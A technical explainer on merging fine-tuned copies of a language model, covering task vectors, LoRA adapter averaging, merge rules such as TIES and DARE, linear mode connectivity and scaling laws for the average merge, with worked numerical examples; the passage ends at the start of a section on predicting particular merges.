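# Fine-tuning copies of a model on different data and merging them: effects on behaviour and predictability

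## Copies, fine-tuning and the arithmetic of merging

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The networks are usually copies of a single language model that developers have trained further on different data, such as mathematics problems for one copy and medical questions for another. The merged model is the same size as each copy and takes the same amount of computation to run. Developers merge models to put several skills into one model, or to reuse models whose training data they do not have. The arithmetic is simple, but the merged model's behaviour is much harder to predict, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights.

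### Weights, fine-tuning and updates

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine this function. Most of them are in matrices that transform the signals passing from layer to layer. Training sets the weights using one batch of text after another. The training program runs each batch through the model, measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. All the copies start from the same trained model, called the base model. Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure from the base model's weights on a smaller, chosen dataset.

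Two copies of a base model start with identical weights. If one trains on contracts and the other on poems, their first batches produce different updates, so the copies differ after one step. Each later update starts from that copy's current weights, and the differences accumulate over the run. Copies also diverge on the same data if the training settings vary. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model 72 times for one task, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and a few other settings, and got 72 different sets of weights.

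A fine-tuned copy that goes into a merge is a parent. Its update is its weights minus the base model's weights:

τ = θ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the list of all the base model's weights, θ is the same list for the parent, and τ is the entry-by-entry difference between them. Adding τ to θ₀ gives θ. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and much of the literature uses that term. The entries of τ are typically small. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found them mostly within 0.002 of zero after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with around 0.03 when developers had instead continued the base model's original, broad training.

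A full update is as large as the model itself, which makes a collection of parents expensive to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, got round this by restricting the form an update can take. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, their adapter stores two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + BA

The number r is the rank, and it can be very small. GPT-3's largest square attention matrices measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. At rank 4, the two factors together hold 98,304. Training changes A and B but not W₀. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. In practice, the product BA is also multiplied by a fixed scale, which the formulas below omit. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, the file for one fine-tuned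 version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Adapters also make it practical to train hundreds of parents and compare their updates. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to train one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine between two of them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, averaged 0.0066 over all 11,175 pairs. This low average doesn't by itself show that the articles caused the difference, because each adapter starts from its own random A, and identical training signals would still have given only about 0.0018. Pulici and colleagues found better evidence that the data affects the update's direction by training some adapters on questions about one article placed beside the text of another. Distances between these updates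 tracked the subject of the text (correlation 0.22) and hardly tracked the subject of the questions (0.03).

### The merge rules

A merge rule is the formula that combines the updates. The oldest is the average. Each parent gets a mixing weight w, the mixing weights sum to 1, and the merged model is

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ = θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + … + wₙτₙ

A weighted average of the parent models equals the base model plus the weighted sum of their updates when the mixing weights sum to 1, because the base model is then counted once. With equal weights, each of n parents contributes 1/n of its update, so a merge of ten parents includes a tenth of each update.

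Task arithmetic, the rule that Ilharco and colleagues proposed, drops the requirement that the shares sum to 1. It adds the updates and scales the total by a number λ:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Without such data, a common default is 0.4. A negative λ moves the model away from what a parent learned, and Ilharco and colleagues used this to weaken unwanted behaviour.

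SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, merges two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. With Ω for the angle between the two weight vectors and t for the share of the second parent,

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

SLERP is used because averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes SLERP as holding the length constant, but this is true only if the two vectors are equally long. When two parents have each moved only slightly from the same base, their full weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the angle Ω between them is tiny. As Ω shrinks, the two coefficients approach 1 − t and t, which makes SLERP on the full weights almost the same as a weighted average. SLERP differs substantially from a weighted average when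 it is applied to the updates alone, where the angles are wide.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a three-step merging rule meant to reduce interference, the loss of one parent's ability because another parent's update changes the same computation. Yadav and colleagues traced interference to two causes. Unimportant entries in the other parents' updates dilute the entries that matter to one parent, and entries with opposite signs cancel.

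1. Trim: in each update, keep the k per cent of entries that are largest in absolute size and set the rest to zero.
2. Choose signs: for each weight, add up the remaining entries across parents and take the sign of the sum.
3. Average: for each weight, take the mean of the non-zero entries that have the chosen sign, ignoring the others.

The merged model is θ₀ plus λ times the result. Without held-out data, the recipe keeps the top 20 per cent of entries and sets λ = 1. Step 2 chooses the sign with the larger total size, although Song and Zheng, like some others, call it a majority vote. If three parents have the entries 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3 for a weight, TIES picks the plus sign because 0.9 is larger than 0.2 + 0.3, whereas a majority vote would pick the minus.

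DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p), before another rule combines the updates. The expected value of an entry τ stays the same, since (1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ. Yu and colleagues extend this to the output of a layer, whose expected value does not change either because each output is a sum of inputs times weights. They could drop 90 per cent of the entries, and in some cases 99, with little loss of performance, but dropping only 30 or 40 per cent without rescaling noticeably hurt their models.

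DARE leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged, but that is an average over many random draws, and a developer makes only one. The variance it adds to an entry τ is τ²p/(1 − p), or 9τ² at p = 0.9 and 99τ² at p = 0.99. This noise is tolerable when the entries are small, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the method broke down on the larger updates from continued broad training. DARE has to be combined with a merging rule, and *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) gives the usual names for the combinations: DARE-Linear with task arithmetic and DARE-TIES with TIES.

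### One pair of parents, several merged models

A merged model with only three weights might have two parents with updates (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.6, 0.9). The updates have opposite signs for the first weight and are similar for the second. For the third, the second parent's update is much larger than the first's.

Averaging the updates (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.6, 0.9) gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.5). If TIES keeps only the two entries largest in magnitude from each update, they become (0.8, −0.4, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0.9). Trimming has removed the −0.2, so no signs conflict, and averaging the non-zero entries for each weight gives (0.8, −0.5, 0.9). If TIES keeps all three entries, the signs conflict on the first weight, and the sign step drops the −0.2 because 0.8 outweighs it. The 0.1 now stays in the average, which lowers the third entry of the result to 0.5.

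With p = 0.5, DARE doubles the entries it keeps, and the thinned updates are then averaged. If the random draw keeps the first and third entries of the first update and the second entry of the second, the thinned updates are (1.6, 0, 0.2) and (0, −1.2, 0), and their average is (0.8, −0.6, 0.1). If it keeps the other three entries instead, the average is (−0.2, −0.4, 0.9).

| Rule | Merged update | Length |
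| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | (0.3, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.77 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (0.24, −0.4, 0.4) | 0.61 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (0.6, −1.0, 1.0) | 1.54 |
| SLERP on the updates, t = 0.5 | (0.39, −0.65, 0.65) | 1.00 |
| TIES, two largest entries, λ = 1 | (0.8, −0.5, 0.9) | 1.30 |
| TIES, all entries, λ = 1 | (0.8, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.07 |
| DARE and average, one draw | (0.8, −0.6, 0.1) | 1.00 |
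| DARE and average, opposite draw | (−0.2, −0.4, 0.9) | 1.00 |

The parents' updates have lengths 0.9 and 1.1, so the average lies closer to the base model than either parent. The TIES merge is further from the base than both parents when it keeps the two largest entries, and its distance falls between theirs when it keeps all three. The first weight moves in opposite directions in the two DARE draws. This is an extreme case because the example has only three weights. In a real layer, thousands of these random changes contribute to each output and largely cancel out.

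TIES keeps the first parent's 0.8 in full and discards the second parent's −0.2. This assumes that small entries do not matter much. Yadav and colleagues supported that assumption by showing that, averaged over eleven task-specific models, keeping only the top 20 per cent of entries gave about the same performance as keeping them all. They measured performance only on the task each model had trained for, so they would not have detected changes in other behaviour that depended on the discarded entries.

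The name of a rule does not always identify the formula, either. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a "TIES-style" rule for pairs that takes the larger entry where signs conflict, interpolates where they agree, and prunes a weight only if the larger of the two entries falls below a threshold. Applied to the two updates here with a threshold of 0.3 and equal shares, it gives (0.8, −0.5, 0.5), since the 0.1 is kept alongside the 0.9. *Latent Merger* (2026) trims and chooses signs on the adapters' stored matrices, and Pulici and colleagues likewise apply TIES to A and B separately, which differs from applying TIES to the updates. Reconstructing a merge therefore requires the exact parents, the formula as implemented, its settings and, for DARE, the random draw.

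### Averaging adapters: factors or updates

An adapter stores its update as two matrices, A and B, which are multiplied together. Averaging the A's, averaging the B's and multiplying the results gives a different model from averaging the updates.

Let the two parents' updates be B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, with mixing weights λ and 1 − λ. Averaging the updates gives

λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂

Averaging the factors first gives (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂), which multiplies out to

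λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, write out this expansion to explain why they merge updates. Each parent's own term shrinks, from a half to a quarter in an equal merge, and two cross terms appear, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which no training run produced. A picks out features of the layer's input and B turns them into changes in its output, so a cross term applies the response one parent learned to the features the other learned to detect.

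An adapter's factors are not unique, because flipping the sign of every entry in both B and A leaves the product BA unchanged. Two adapters could therefore hold the same update, one with factors B and A and the other with −B and −A. Averaging their factors would give zero, although averaging their updates would return the update they share. Independent training runs are unlikely to produce exact cancellation, but partial cancellation is to be expected, because any invertible mixing of the r internal directions in one factor can be undone in the other, leaving BA unchanged. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns of this cancellation and proposes rotating the adapters' internal directions to align them before averaging. After alignment, the product of the averaged factors still combines factors from different adapters.

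The damage done by cross terms probably depends on how alike the adapters are, so a figure from one collection should not be applied to another. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately reduced performance by more than 10 per cent on average, and attributes this to the cross terms. Pulici and colleagues, however, merged n of their Wikipedia adapters by summing each factor separately and scaling each sum by 1/√n, which gives every parent's own update the proper share of 1/n but leaves n(n − 1) cross terms in place. On questions asked with the article in the prompt, this did about as well as averaging the updates and compressing the result back to the original rank, and in some settings slightly better. They suggest, but have not tested, that adapters trained in one common format share input directions, so the cross terms mostly add back something common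 to all of them.

The shrinking of the own terms is easier to isolate because of a mistake in Pulici and colleagues' first runs. They scaled each factor by 1/n, so every update entered the merge at 1/n² of its trained size. Retention, here the merged model's score divided by the parent's, fell smoothly from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32. They attributed this decline to merging itself until correcting the scale removed it.

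Averaging updates exactly is not difficult. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which describes an image model, stacks the A matrices on top of one another and sets the B matrices side by side, each multiplied by its mixing weight. The product of the two large matrices is exactly the weighted sum of the updates, with no cross terms, but its rank grows with the number of parents. Alternatively, one can average the full updates and keep the best approximation at the original rank, as *Latent Merger* does for one of its baselines, which loses a little in the compression. Averaging updates and averaging factors are both in current use. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) averages factors unless it states otherwise, so a report that someone "averaged the adapters" is not enough to tell which merged model they produced.

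### Merging, data mixing and ensembles

Data mixing has the same goal as merging, but it combines the datasets and fine-tunes one copy on all of them. Every training step starts from weights that both datasets have already shaped, so if the contracts change a weight in a way that makes the poems worse, later batches of poems can change it back. In a merge, each parent is trained without the other's data, and no training follows the merge to repair conflicts. However, data mixing needs all the data in one place and a new training run for each new recipe, whereas anyone who has the parents' weights can merge them and change the mixing weights afterwards in minutes.

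Zangooei and colleagues give a neat account of how the two results relate, in an idealised setting. Approximate the error on each dataset by a bowl, with its lowest point where a parent trained on that dataset alone would end up. Along any one direction in weight space, let the two lowest points be a₁ and a₂ and let the steepness of the bowls be h₁ and h₂. If a share w of the mixed data comes from the first dataset, training on the mixture ends at

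(w·h₁·a₁ + (1 − w)·h₂·a₂) / (w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂)

A merge with mixing weight w ends at w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂, however steep the bowls are. Suppose a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and the shares are equal. In a direction where the first bowl is nine times as steep as the second, joint training settles at 0.9, close to the first dataset's optimum. In a direction where the second is nine times as steep, it settles at 0.1. The merge gives 0.5 in both directions, and no single mixing weight can give 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Merging and data mixing agree only where the two bowls are equally steep in every direction. The derivation assumes that the bowls are a good approximation near the base model, that training reaches the bottom, and that the limited rank of adapters can be ignored, so it explains why the results differ but doesn't establish which method is better on a given pair of datasets.

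An ensemble, the other alternative to merging, runs every parent on the input and averages their answers (for a language model, their scores for the next token). As Wortsman and colleagues set out, an ensemble of k parents takes k times the computation and memory of one model, while a merged model takes only as much as a single parent. An ensemble also leaves each parent unchanged. The two methods would be equivalent if a network's output were a linear function of its weights, but it is not, because of the cross terms described in the last section. These arise even in a network with just two layers, which multiply by a and then by b. An ensemble of two parents computes the average of a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, while the merged model multiplies the average of the a's by the average of the b's, so its output also contains a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. Averaging the updates exactly within each layer does not remove these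 cross terms between layers. In Wortsman and colleagues' case the gap was small. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, an ensemble of their fine-tuned models scored 81.2 per cent and a merge of selected ones scored 81.0 per cent.

### Early history

Weight averaging started inside single training runs. Song and Zheng trace it to two sources. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved that averaging the successive positions of a noisy optimisation process makes it converge faster. In 2018, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues brought the idea to modern networks with stochastic weight averaging, which averages snapshots from the later part of a run.

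Model soups extended this in 2022 to separate runs on the same task. Wortsman and colleagues averaged many fine-tuned models instead of keeping only the best one. Their most successful version added a model to the average only if it did not lower the score on held-out data. With a large image model, this brought ImageNet accuracy to 90.94 per cent, against 90.78 for the best single run. They built on a 2020 observation that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in one connected region of low error, which is also the usual explanation for why averaging them does not ruin the result.

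Task arithmetic, first published in December 2022, extended merging to parent models fine-tuned on different tasks. When Ilharco and colleagues added the updates from pairs of image classifiers, the merged models kept 98.9 per cent of their parents' accuracy on average. Their best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted that update from the original model, which reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. The merging rules TIES and DARE followed in 2023. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) describes the open-source toolkit that made these rules and SLERP accessible to hobbyists. Merged models soon filled the top places of a public leaderboard for open models.

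These numbers come from image classifiers and from language models that are now several generations old, so they are no guide to how well a merge of current models will turn out. But the adapter studies of autumn 2026 still use the same formulas (weighted averages, TIES and DARE), mostly with small adaptations.

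## What theory and large sweeps predict about the average merge

A merged model sits at a point in weight space that no training run visited, so it is not obvious why it should work. Explanations start from the loss, the number that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the loss rises by one nat, the geometric mean of those probabilities falls by a factor of about 2.7.

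### The straight line between two copies

Every weighted average of two models θ₁ and θ₂ lies on the straight line between them, at (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ for some α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the mean loss of its two ends:

barrier = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, and accepted a rise of up to 2 percentage points. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, trained both copies to the end with the data in different random orders, and tested 30 points on the line between the results. When they made the copies before any training, the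 error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for all but their smallest network. The barrier vanished when they made the copies after 3 per cent of training for a small network, and after 20 per cent for ResNet-50, a larger one. Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, but the result was the same in the two networks where Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full number of steps anyway.

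Fine-tuned copies of one base model separate very late in this sense. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, whether on photographs, quick drawings or chest X-rays. Two models trained from scratch on the same images did have a barrier, even when they started from identical random weights. So shared training matters in addition to a shared starting point.

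The usual explanation is that a network's neurons have no natural order. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. Song and Zheng note that with L hidden layers of n neurons each, (n!)^L different sets of weights give the same function. Two independently trained networks may learn similar features in different positions, in which case averaging blends unrelated neurons. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) randomly reordered the inner neurons of one block of layers in a small Qwen model. The block's output stayed the same up to rounding, but the cosine between the reordered weights and the same weights in the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Fine-tuning evidently keeps the base model's order. For unrelated networks, one can search for the best-matching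 order before averaging, but this doesn't always work. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report that barriers between image networks of ordinary width stay large even after this alignment.

Distance matters too. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the midpoint of two models:

L(midpoint) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (C/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here C is the largest curvature of the loss. On clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two fine-tuned models and 822 between two trained from scratch. If the curvature is the same for both pairs, the bound is about 21 times larger for the second. The bound is only an upper limit on the damage, so a distant pair may still merge well.

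There is less direct evidence for language models. Wang interpolated between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and in four cases (two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) found no barrier on ordinary text. But merging depends on the path between two fine-tuned copies of the same base, not the path from one copy to the base. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) comes closer by examining a path between two versions of a language model, one trained by evolution strategies (which try random changes to the weights) and the other by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy changed smoothly along the path, and intermediate models often matched or beat both ends. However, both versions were trained on the same tasks.

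Connectivity can fail even with a shared base. Wang found that the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the path for the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which start from the general base model but go through long further training on code or mathematics. It rose by 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, whose instruction tuning moved the weights unusually far. The loss climbed towards the base end, although the base models predict ordinary text well. Wang seems to have interpolated only the transformer blocks and kept the other version's embedding and output layers. If so, the model at the base end is a hybrid, and the rise shows that its parts no longer work together, which is still a bad sign for merging but does not measure a loss barrier between two working models.

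Training settings also matter. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that image models stayed linearly connected to their starting point after fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, but not at a large one, and that the disconnected models relied on different cues in the images. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the averaged model's error in which more fine-tuning steps improve the fit to the training data but increase sensitivity to which examples the data contained. Consistent with this, merges across 20 image tasks improved and then worsened as fine-tuning went on. The extreme case is merge collapse, a severe loss of ability on a task that a parent did well.

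A result on BERT, an early language model, is the hardest to reconcile with the simple story. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies fine-tuned from the same base on the same data, with only the random seed changed. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into two clusters, with little or no barrier inside each cluster and large barriers between them. Copies in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while those in the other were sensitive to syntax. This difference barely showed in ordinary test scores and became clear only on specially built sentences. The seed also set the starting weights of a new output layer, so the copies did not start out completely identical. A language model fine-tuned without a new output layer may be less prone to such splits.

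### Updates that add without disturbing each other

Linear mode connectivity is about one loss on one dataset. If one parent learned contracts and the other poems, a merge has to do well on two losses at once, and each parent may be no better than the base model on the other's data. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identified the condition under which adding updates works perfectly in such a case. They call it weight disentanglement. With f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, it requires

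f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x that belongs to task t

and, for every x that belongs to none of the tasks, the base model's output f(x; θ₀). In other words, the merged model answers a question about contracts exactly as if the poetry update had never gone in.

No real model meets this condition exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of updates departs from it. For each task, they take the share of inputs on which the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only that task's update. They add the two shares to get the disentanglement error. If the predictions differ on 6 per cent of the contracts and 10 per cent of the poems, the error is 0.16. In CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the error was small near the base weights and grew once the scales α₁ and α₂ went above 1. This fits the common experience that task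 arithmetic usually works best with a scale below 1. A network with random weights lacked the property, so pretraining seems to produce it.

A tempting explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes in proportion:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

The effects of several updates would then add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting the sum of eight updates into the linear approximation instead of the real network. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 57.1 per cent, against 71.4 per cent for the real network, so the real merged model relied on more than the linear part of the updates' effects. The linear version kept a larger share of its single-task models' accuracy (81.9 against 76.5 per cent), so it was better disentangled but less capable. Updates can still interfere with each other in a perfectly linear model. If the poetry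 update changes the answers about contracts, the merged model will show that change in full.

The definition assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap, which is natural for an image model that classifies road signs and satellite photographs but much less so for a language model. Fine-tuning for a cheerful tone can affect the answer to any prompt, and if a second update makes answers terse, the definition doesn't cover what the merged model should do. Disentanglement also concerns only how faithfully the merged model reproduces its parents, so a merged model that faithfully reproduces a bad parent satisfies it.

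### Why the average merge follows a floor plus A/k

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a merge of k parents performs on average when the parents are picked at random from a larger collection, rather than whether particular updates interfere with each other. The result follows from elementary statistics.

Suppose that the updates v₁, …, vₖ are independent draws from a population with mean μ and covariance Σ (for a single weight, Σ is just the variance). An equal-weight merge is

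θ = θ₀ + (c/k)(v₁ + … + vₖ) = θ₀ + cμ + ε

where c is the total scale, 1 for a plain average, and ε is the amount by which these k parents happen to miss the population mean. The average of ε is zero. Its covariance is c²Σ/k, because the variance of a sum of k independent terms is k times that of one term, and dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k².

The next step expands the loss to second order around the point θ₀ + cμ, with a for the slope there and H for the matrix of curvatures:

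L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + aᵀε + ½εᵀHε

Over many random picks of parents, the slope term averages out to zero, because misses in opposite directions cancel. The curvature term doesn't, because near the bottom of a valley a miss in either direction costs something. Its average is ½c²Tr(HΣ)/k, where the trace Tr(HΣ) adds up spread times curvature over all directions in weight space. The expected loss is therefore

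E[L] ≈ L∞ + A/k, with L∞ = L(θ₀ + cμ) and A = ½c²Tr(HΣ)

and the part left out shrinks faster, as k to the power −3/2.

A model with one weight x illustrates the mechanism. Its loss is (x − 1)², the base model is at 0, and the updates have mean 1 and variance 0.25. The average of k updates has mean 1 and variance 0.25/k, so the expected loss, which is the expected squared distance from 1, is exactly 0.25/k. The formula gives the same result, because the curvature is 2, which makes A = ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and L∞ = 0. The expected loss is 0.25 for one parent, 0.125 for two merged parents and 0.05 for five, compared with a loss of 1 for the base model.

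If the updates had mean 0.6 instead, the expected loss would be 0.16 + 0.25/k. Adding parents would never bring it below 0.16, because the parents share that error and averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. "Floor" is thus a slightly misleading word for L∞, which is the loss at the average update and may be far above the lowest loss the model could reach. When the updates have almost nothing in common, as with the nearly perpendicular Wikipedia adapters of Pulici and colleagues, μ is close to zero and the floor is close to the base model's loss.

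Dividing by k is essential because, with the fixed λ of ordinary task arithmetic, each added parent moves the merged model further from the base model on average. In the first version of the example, ten parents at λ = 0.4 would put x at 4 on average, for an expected loss of 9.4. Wang and colleagues avoid this by holding the total scale of their task-arithmetic merges at 0.8. The derivation also assumes that the second-order expansion holds throughout the region where the merges fall, which is much like assuming linear mode connectivity. It doesn't strictly cover TIES, because the sign TIES chooses for each weight depends on all the parents together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is not a step-by-step derivation for TIES or DARE, and rely on the fitted constants to absorb the difference.

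### The test on 10,866 merged models

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on nine domains separately (five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code), always with the same settings. Then they merged subsets of one to nine parents by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For the smaller models they tried every subset, and for those above 8 billion parameters a random sample. This made 10,866 merged models, which they scored by cross-entropy on held-out text. To the average over subsets they fitted

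E[L] = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ)/(k + b)

where N is the number of parameters, the first two terms are the floor, and b is a small correction for low k. The dependence on N is an empirical fit and not part of the derivation.

The formula fits closely, with R² (the share of the variation that it accounts for) above 0.98 overall, but much of that variation comes from model size, which is easy to predict. Among merges of all nine parents, the average loss fell by 42 per cent from the smallest model to the 32-billion-parameter one, from 0.739 to 0.430. Going from one parent to nine lowered it by only 9.5 per cent in the smallest model and 12.8 per cent in the 32-billion one. Fits at a single size are better evidence for the 1/k shape. On two Llama models their R² was 0.999 and 0.995, though each fit had three adjustable constants for nine points. Larger models have lower loss almost entirely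 because their floor is lower. Under plain averaging, γ was below 0.01 in seven of the nine domains, so A hardly shrank there as the models grew.

The median merge reached 85 per cent of the total improvement with five parents and 90 per cent with six. With eight parents at 32 billion parameters, the four rules were within about 2 per cent of each other, so the choice of rule mattered little. TIES at full strength on the 3-billion-parameter model did not follow the smooth decline and needed an extra term in the formula.

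The figure of "five or six" partly reflects the pool of nine, however. Wang and colleagues also merged up to 16 parents on a 3-billion Llama model, adding domains such as Japanese, medicine and Java. Average loss again fell steadily, from 0.777 with two parents to 0.644 with 16, but only 54 per cent of that drop had happened by six parents, compared with 76 per cent under a pure 1/k curve. The formula fits this slower decline only if b is about 5, which is no longer a small correction. In a larger or more varied collection, parents beyond the sixth may therefore still be useful.

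The forecasting procedure is more helpful for that purpose than the rule of thumb. The developer measures the average loss with one, two and four parents, solves for the three unknowns L∞, A and b, and uses them to predict the rest of the curve. If the three losses are 0.760, 0.740 and 0.724, the solution is L∞ = 0.70, A = 0.12 and b = 1, and the forecast for nine parents is 0.712. Wang and colleagues report low errors for such forecasts across domains and merge rules. But each of the three points is an average over subsets. With nine parents there are 9 single models, 36 pairs and 126 sets of four, so computing the averages exactly takes 171 of the 511 possible evaluations, unless the developer samples. Fitting three unknowns to three points also leaves no data to check whether the formula fits.

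Merges of more parents also differed less from one another. In theory, the variance of the loss should fall as 1/k, or faster if the average update is already at the minimum of the loss. At 32 billion parameters under plain averaging, the variance between subsets fell from 0.00097 with two parents to between 0.00003 and 0.00004 with eight, a factor of 24 to 32 rather than the 4 expected from 1/k. The fall was steeper because the pool had only nine parents, so any two sets of eight shared at least seven. The standard correction for drawing without repeats multiplies the variance by (9 − k)/8, which raises the predicted factor to 28. (The correction doesn't change the shape of the average curve, since it only adds a constant and changes A.) In the pool of 16, the standard deviation rose from 0.031 with two parents to 0.046 with six before dropping to 0.016 with 14.

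The finding that merge order soon stops mattering has a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues used DARE to add parents one at a time in many different orders, and compared the losses at each step. At 32 billion parameters, the gap in loss between the best and worst order shrank from 0.087 with one parent to 0.015 with eight. A single parent has no order, so the first gap can only reflect which parent was chosen. The experiment mostly measures how much the choice of parents matters, and few choices remain once the merge includes eight of the nine.

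### Particular merges and rare behaviours

The law predicts the expected cross-entropy over random subsets merged with equal weights. A developer usually has a particular set of parents in mind, and their merge can do better or worse than the average. In the one-weight example, parents with updates of 1.5 and 1.3 merge to 1.4, which has a loss of 0.16. The expected loss for two parents is 0.125, and the second parent alone has a loss of 0.09. Real parents also differ systematically, not just by chance. At 32 billion parameters, adding the biology parent lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076 on average, while adding the algebra parent raised the loss on physics by 0.026. The law averages over such pairings, so it can't be used to choose between them.

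A lower loss does not translate directly into better behaviour either. When Wang and colleagues merged five parents on Llama-3.1-8B by task arithmetic, mean accuracy over a set of benchmarks rose from 0.41 with one parent to 0.47 with five. But the average refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 48 per cent with one parent to 52 per cent with three, then fell to 43 per cent with all five. The parent trained for safety refused 82 per cent of the requests by itself, 86 per cent when merged with the parent that was best at code, and only 54 per cent when merged with the one that was best at mathematics. Wang and colleagues do not claim that benchmark scores follow the law, and they leave safety to future work.

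Average loss can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose that a merged model goes badly wrong on one text in 100,000, with a loss 5 nats higher there. If the texts are equally long, its average loss rises by 0.00005 nats, which is hundreds of times smaller than the gap between the best and worst eight-parent merges at 32 billion parameters. The derivation also treats each update's deviation from the mean as noise, although that deviation includes whatever one parent learned that the others did not. An equal merge of k parents shrinks that part to 1/k of its size. The behaviour that depends on it might then weaken in proportion, survive intact or disappear, and an average over tokens and subsets cannot show which.

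## Experiments on how particular merges turn out

The scaling law describes only the average over random parents, so a developer with particular parents needs another way to tell whether their merge will work, preferably before building it. Testing one pair takes little compute, but ten candidate parents allow 1,013 different merges of two or more, each with many possible mixing weights. Several studies from 2026 therefore looked for measurements that predict how a merge will turn out. Their findings differ on whether success depends mainly on the individual parent or on the combination.

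### Mergeability as a property of one parent

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give each update a mergeability score. To compute it, they merge the update with randomly chosen partners and test the merged model on the update's own task. They repeat this with fresh partners and average the results.

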